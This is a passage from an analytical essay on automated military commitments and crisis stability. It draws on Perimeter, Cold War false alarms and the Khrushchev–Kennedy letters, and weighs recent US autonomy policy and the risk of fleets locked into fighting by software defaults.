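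On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and took them for an unremarkable test. Blair (1993) revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the launches had been an exercise of Perimeter, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed. Because American analysts had not recognised the exercise, the commitment it rehearsed could hardly have made Washington more cautious. Announcing the commitment might not have helped much either. Podvig notes that the United States was sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

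Perimeter also had a purpose that did not depend on the Americans knowing about it. Two Soviet insiders quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* said it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on an uncertain alarm. In this respect Perimeter gave people more time to decide, whereas a lockout at sea takes that time away.

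Two systems like Perimeter could also face each other for decades without starting a war. The fleets at the strait fight because each one's rule sends it to the same shoal, whereas Perimeter would act only after nuclear weapons exploded. Two such systems would therefore start a war by themselves only if a mistake triggered one of them. That would require several things to go wrong at once, but they were not independent. In a crisis, the leaders might already have sent the preliminary command, and one accidental explosion in Moscow could both set off the sensors and kill the leadership.

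Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, adds that somebody might deliberately trigger a fully automatic system through a cyberattack or a false-flag operation. He also gives Schelling's argument for such a system, that an enemy gains less by testing a government's nerve if the response does not depend on nerve. Johnson accepts that the arguments on both sides are mostly deductive because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation.

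### American predelegation and launch on warning

The United States relied more on people and deadlines. Under predelegation, a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, such as when an attack has cut them off from Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this. Eisenhower's instructions stayed secret for decades, so they were a poor signal too.

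Launch on warning means firing missiles when radars and satellites indicate an attack, before any warheads have landed. The United States kept this option for its land-based missiles in the later Cold War. The president still had to give the order, but was under heavy pressure to decide within minutes, because waiting for certainty might mean losing the missiles.

The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose to absorb an attack before retaliating. According to Podvig, American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and Soviet radars could not detect an attack early enough for launch on warning. Soviet planners were also content with a small surviving force. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. From the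 early 1980s, the Soviet Union prepared to launch while an attack was still under way, but the decision to launch still depended on detecting the first explosions.

By the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a partly automatic posture. If both had launched on warning, a false alarm in one country could have caused a real launch, and the other country would then have received a correct warning. Because the Soviet Union waited for explosions before launching, a false alarm in Moscow was much less likely to start that sequence.

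### Alarms that people disbelieved

The people who received false alarms were another safeguard. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could find no visual confirmation and judged the alarm false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and a real one would involve far more missiles. Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger, because higher command centres would probably have recognised the mistake without Petrov and could at that point have sent at most the preliminary command.

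In January 1978, a commander showing a radar station to a visiting official ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Data showing a missile attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. An army command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent a combat alert order to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one put its unit on alert, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Thirty copies of the same program would probably all have carried out the order. But the officers' scepticism might also have delayed their response to a genuine order.

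These safeguards would have been weaker in a crisis. Petrov distrusted the alarm partly because he did not expect an attack out of nowhere. An officer who got the same alarm during a confrontation over Berlin or Cuba would have had less reason to doubt it, and his leaders might already have put their forces on higher alert.

### Khrushchev's knot

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and declared a naval "quarantine" of the island. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote President John F. Kennedy a letter, which the US embassy in Moscow translated and cabled to Washington (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). Khrushchev compared the crisis to a rope that Kennedy had tied into "the knot of war", and urged that neither side pull on its end. He warned that pulling would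 tighten the knot until even the man who had tied it could not undo it and it would have to be cut. He also wrote that once war broke out, the two leaders would not be able to stop it.

Khrushchev was one of the two leaders who could have caused a mutual lock-in, and his knot metaphor described how it would happen. The knot tightens gradually, as in Fearon's model, where each day of confrontation makes retreat harder. Both sides can stop pulling while the knot is still loose enough to untie, but they have no such chance if a lockout takes effect at once.

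The letter was also a bargaining move. Khrushchev blamed Kennedy for the crisis, called the quarantine piracy, and insisted that the missiles were defensive. He warned that if Kennedy meant to start a war, the Soviet Union would have no choice but to accept the challenge. Khrushchev wanted Kennedy to back down, so he had reason to make the shared danger sound frightening. But he also offered to stop sending arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade, which suggests that he wanted a way out as well as an advantage.

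Kennedy answered on the evening of 27 October, about a day and a half after the letter reached the embassy. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), he first asked the Soviet Union to stop work on the missile bases. If it removed the missiles, the United States would end the quarantine and publicly pledge not to invade Cuba, as Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) recounts. His government also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession that would have been harder to make in public.

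The two leaders exchanged ten letters during the crisis. In his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, Khrushchev welcomed measures to prevent contact between the two sides' ships. This diplomacy required forces that could wait while letters were delivered and answered. If two fleets had begun a twelve-hour lockout when the letter about the knot arrived, they would have fought before Kennedy replied.

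### Days, seconds and peaceful endings

Mobilisation in 1914 committed governments over several days and relied on thousands of people, some of whom could hold back an order. The Tsar's cancellation on 29 July worked because officers had not yet sent the telegrams. Software can carry out an order in seconds, with nobody able to delay it. But a programmer can build in a pause or a recall signal much more easily than a railway staff can turn round an army. 1914 and the Cold War are therefore a better guide to how leaders handle pressure than to how often automated forces would collide.

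The peaceful end of the Cold War is weak evidence of how safe its procedures were. Suppose there were ten serious crises, each with the same independent risk of a collision. If that risk was 2%, as in the illustration of two navies that can commit, the chance of all ten ending peacefully was 82%. If it was 20%, the chance was still 11%. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten peaceful endings rule out only a risk above about 26% per crisis.

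The evidence about near misses is also thin. Podvig reports that there are almost no documents on Soviet accidents, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The evidence may be biased too, because a crisis that had ended in nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

The case of 1914 has the opposite bias, since historians study its railway timetables so closely only because the war happened. Austria-Hungary and Russia also strengthened their forces near their shared border during a Balkan crisis in the winter of 1912–13, but they later sent the extra troops home. Far fewer people have asked whether the railways nearly caused a war then.

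## What militaries are automating now and why

The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits a speed race far better than a commitment race. In a commitment race, states would advertise that they can't recall their forces, and their rivals would hold back. In a speed race, both sides would keep automating and neither would advertise that it was losing control. Most of the evidence is American, because the United States publishes more of its military orders than China or Russia.

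### The American case for speed

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system may do something its users did not intend.

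Much of the strategy is about adopting software quickly. Hegseth wants the armed forces to have new commercial AI models within 30 days of public release, and he created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Some of his lead projects are closer to combat. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to a strike on a target. A force that changes its software every few weeks has little time to learn how each version behaves in a crisis, although buying software quickly does not take decisions away from people the way fast-reacting weapons do.

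Another project, Project Grant, concerns deterrence, which Hegseth wants to move from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This is the closest the strategy comes to discussing crisis bargaining, and it is too vague to show what the project would do. Still, "dynamic pressure" sounds like something a commander can adjust as the rival responds, which a lockout would prevent.

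In June, Hegseth put most uncrewed and autonomous programmes under a single office, explaining in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year and that the United States had been slow to field them at scale. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, arguing that war was changing too quickly for the Pentagon's existing procedures. It also gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

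The new command is still a plan. Hegseth ordered officials to prepare a path to it by October 2027, and its commander would need Senate confirmation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). U.S. Southern Command, a regional headquarters, moved sooner and established its own Autonomous Warfare Command, according to its announcement, *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

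Inside Government Contracts reports that the Pentagon has also requested about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, roughly 240 times the group's previous funding of about $226 million. Drone and counter-drone requests total about $74 billion in all. These sums cover many kinds of equipment, including defences against other countries' drones, so they don't show how many weapons will choose their own targets.

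In these orders and speeches, Hegseth's reasons are the output of America's rivals, slow procurement, and the changing pace of war. He does not argue that American threats would be more believable if they relied on autonomous forces that nobody could call off.

### Rules that preserve a way back

American policy on autonomous weapons also gives little support to the idea of a commitment race. Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012 (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), and the latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the department's summary of the policy, weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and must have performed well under realistic conditions. "Appropriate" leaves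 room for weapons that select their own targets. A senior official has to approve the use of lethal autonomous systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the directive's procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area, resist enemy manipulation, and allow for termination. The vessels at the strait might satisfy the limit on area, since they sail to a single shoal, but they would have trouble meeting the termination requirement because nobody could stop them for twelve hours. Rules written to prevent accidents would thus also make a lockout difficult to field, and would give a rival some reason to doubt an American claim that a force was beyond recall.

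In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive, so the rules may change. The deadline was 3 September, and there appears to be no public sign of a new version. Gallego feared that a hurried revision would weaken the safeguards. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause an incident and so lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases. At the strait, a third country could manipulate a weapon in the same way to start a battle that neither North nor South wanted.

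Trump's order requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Trump also accused America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A government that hoped to win games of chicken with automated forces would be more likely to claim that its own military AI lacked human oversight.

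One provision could nevertheless strengthen an American commitment. Trump told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a manufacturer had an off switch, a rival could try to persuade or coerce it into using the switch, as with the third party to the bet in Schelling's house sale. Removing the manufacturer's switch would prevent this, but the chain of command could still shut the system down.

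The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A statute would be firmer than Directive 3000.09, which is only department policy and which Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board appears to have the power to waive.

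Even a statute might permit a lockout if officials decided that switching it on counted as the required human judgment. The vocabulary is loose enough to allow this. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse it with narrower terms.

### China, Russia and nuclear weapons

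Claims about Chinese and Russian automation often come from Americans who want more money or fewer restrictions. For example, The Cipher Brief reports that the United States declined to support a resolution on autonomous weapons because it needed to keep a technological lead over China and Russia. Such statements are better evidence of why the United States is automating than of what China and Russia have built, though American officials may be right about their rivals. Russia has an obvious reason to automate while it is fighting a drone war in Ukraine.

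In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that the United States, China, France and Britain have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. He does not list Russia. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 would extend the principle of human involvement to major conventional operations.

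These promises to keep people in control are the opposite of giving up the ability to back down. They are easy to make and very hard for outsiders to check, so they don't prove that states will keep them. But a state that planned to use automation as a threat would have had good reason not to make them.

Russia's Poseidon comes closest to being an exception. In 2018 Vladimir Putin spoke of an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry "massive nuclear ordnance". In theory, it could wait for years near an enemy's coast, although Horowitz says people dispute whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States rejected that option for its B-21, and in 2016 the general in charge of its bombers said he liked having "the man in the loop".

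Putin publicized Poseidon, as a commitment requires. But the remarks Horowitz quotes describe a vehicle and its warhead, not a rule for firing it that the Kremlin could not revoke.

No state appears to have said publicly that it can't back down because its forces are autonomous. Soviet officials considered announcing an automatic mode for Perimeter, but the leadership never adopted it. The lack of public cases is better evidence about peacetime plans than about what might happen in a crisis, because a government might not think of locking its existing fleet into a commitment until a confrontation had begun. Budgets and strategy papers show why a navy bought its vessels, but an admiral may end up using them differently.

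### Race or routine

Hegseth calls the competition a race, but he also wants a larger budget, which gives him a reason to say so. In a 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Paul Scharre called fears of an AI arms race "overblown", because military spending on AI was still fairly modest and armed forces were adopting it much as they had adopted computers and networks. The American budget request for 2027 makes their point about spending out of date. Their comparison with computers and networks may still be partly right, since a military that has seen drones transform the war in Ukraine would want more of them even if no rival were buying any.

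Scharre and Horowitz still worried about an "arms race in speed". They quoted Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States would do if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that decided faster, "even if they're bad". Fear of being slower than a competitor can keep such a race going even when everyone involved would prefer to keep people in charge. One can therefore reject the arms-race label and still fear the competition, since even modest budgets could buy weapons that leave people no time to intervene.

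Scharre and Horowitz expected this pressure to produce a "race to the bottom" on safety, with each military cutting tests short because it thinks others are doing the same. They noted that Germany in the Second World War diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. Hegseth openly accepts a similar trade when he ranks delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. He reasons as North does in the example of accidents that hurt both sides, where an unsafe machine looks worth deploying if the rival is about to deploy one anyway.

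In 2017 the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer described a different pressure, the advantage of striking first. They argued that when two swarms of autonomous weapons face each other at close range, each side has a reason to attack first, because the side that waits may lose its swarm. This gives neither side a reason to announce that it can't back down, but it could be more dangerous than a contest to commit. In a fight that stayed limited to machines, swarms could meet both of Baliga and Sjöström's conditions for a spiral of aggression.

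The dissertation that RAND published in July 2026 found that autonomous weapons could make war slightly more attractive. It recommends that the United States improve its chances of winning and reduce the cost of mobilising, which would make its commitment to a third country more credible. This credibility comes from being readier to fight, and people still decide whether to do so. The research also found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention in a hypothetical scenario. This is some evidence that sending machines doesn't make it easier to win public support for a war, though the study dates from 2023 and a single scenario isn't conclusive.

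Horowitz argues that leaders generally try to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation and that militaries want weapons that work, which is a reason to doubt that many leaders would want a lockout. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack for them to retaliate. By this reasoning, North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than the United States.

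Horowitz admits that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. His argument is also less reassuring about the shoal, because a leader who would never let a machine start a nuclear war might be willing to give up control of a few uncrewed boats, especially if he thought the fighting would stop there.

Horowitz expects the greatest danger early on, when people trust a new technology more than it deserves. He thinks training and experience can correct this. Training and experience would do less to change Hegseth's position, because he concedes that the systems may be imperfect and still wants them quickly.

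Some governments may automate for reasons that have little to do with their rivals. Autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and Horowitz suggests they may want machines that can't disobey an order or join a coup. A ruler who automates to gain control over his forces would probably keep a way to recall them, so his rivals could reasonably expect him to be able to back down.

### How a fast force becomes a bound one

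Scharre and Horowitz observe that using autonomous systems in a crisis forces leaders to commit to actions chosen in advance, "even if they would rather not". This is riskiest when the people who chose those actions were thinking about how to win a battle rather than avoid one.

Suppose North and South both send their fleets towards the shoal as a show of force, and each government plans to turn back before the fleets meet. The software needs a default for vessels that lose touch with their admiral. If the default is to go home, an enemy could send the whole fleet away with a jammer, so a navy that wants to keep fighting under jamming would tell the vessels to carry on and hold the shoal. That default commits the fleet to standing firm as soon as the radio fails, though the navy's officers might think of it as a technical setting.

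If each fleet loses contact in 30% of crises, and the failures are independent, both lose contact and fight a battle in 9% of crises. That is more than four times the 2% risk for navies that choose deliberately whether to commit. The failures would probably not be independent, because both sides would jam hardest in the most serious crises. The risk could therefore approach 30%.

The deterrent effect would be small. South might know only that North's vessels had stopped answering their admiral, or not even that, and North would have had no reason to publish the default. With the usual payoffs, each side averages −0.9 if both fleets carry on. If North's vessels went home instead, North would average −0.3, because it would lose the shoal whenever South's fleet lost contact but would never fight. A government that compared these averages might change the setting, but one that judged its fleet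 only by how well it fought under jamming would not.

A crew can also lose control while its radios work. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, autonomy now has to be looked for in the software that combines sensor data, selects targets, and decides when to strike, as well as in the drone or missile. Suppose such software proposes a target every ten seconds and an officer needs a minute to check one. The officer can check one in six and must either approve the others on trust or let them go. Under attack, most crews would probably approve them. Both navies could then end up in a battle that nobody had chosen to fight, even though a person had authorised every shot.

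Faster conventional war might also change nuclear procedures. Horowitz describes the fear that a country could lose a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Leaders with this fear might adopt launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Two states that had automated only their conventional forces could then have less time to step back from a nuclear war. Horowitz doubts that this is inevitable, because nuclear planners already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and better early-warning software might give leaders more time.

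### What secrecy hides

DefenseScoop describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09. Hegseth's AI strategy has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for his memorandum. The office that now oversees uncrewed systems can classify information about its technologies and "operational concepts", which might well include the rules for when a vessel fires or turns back.

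Secrecy is less of a problem for judging whether states are trying to win by giving up control, because a government doing this would have to tell its rival that it had given up control. It might do so privately, and the public record would miss it, but a race involving several countries and many disputes would probably leave some public trace.

Secrecy matters more for unintended commitments, which take effect whether or not anyone knows about them. To estimate the risk they pose, an outsider would need to know how many weapons continue an attack after losing contact, how long people have to stop them, and whether rival forces would meet in that time. No government is likely to publish this information, and a navy may not have it until an enemy starts jamming its signals.
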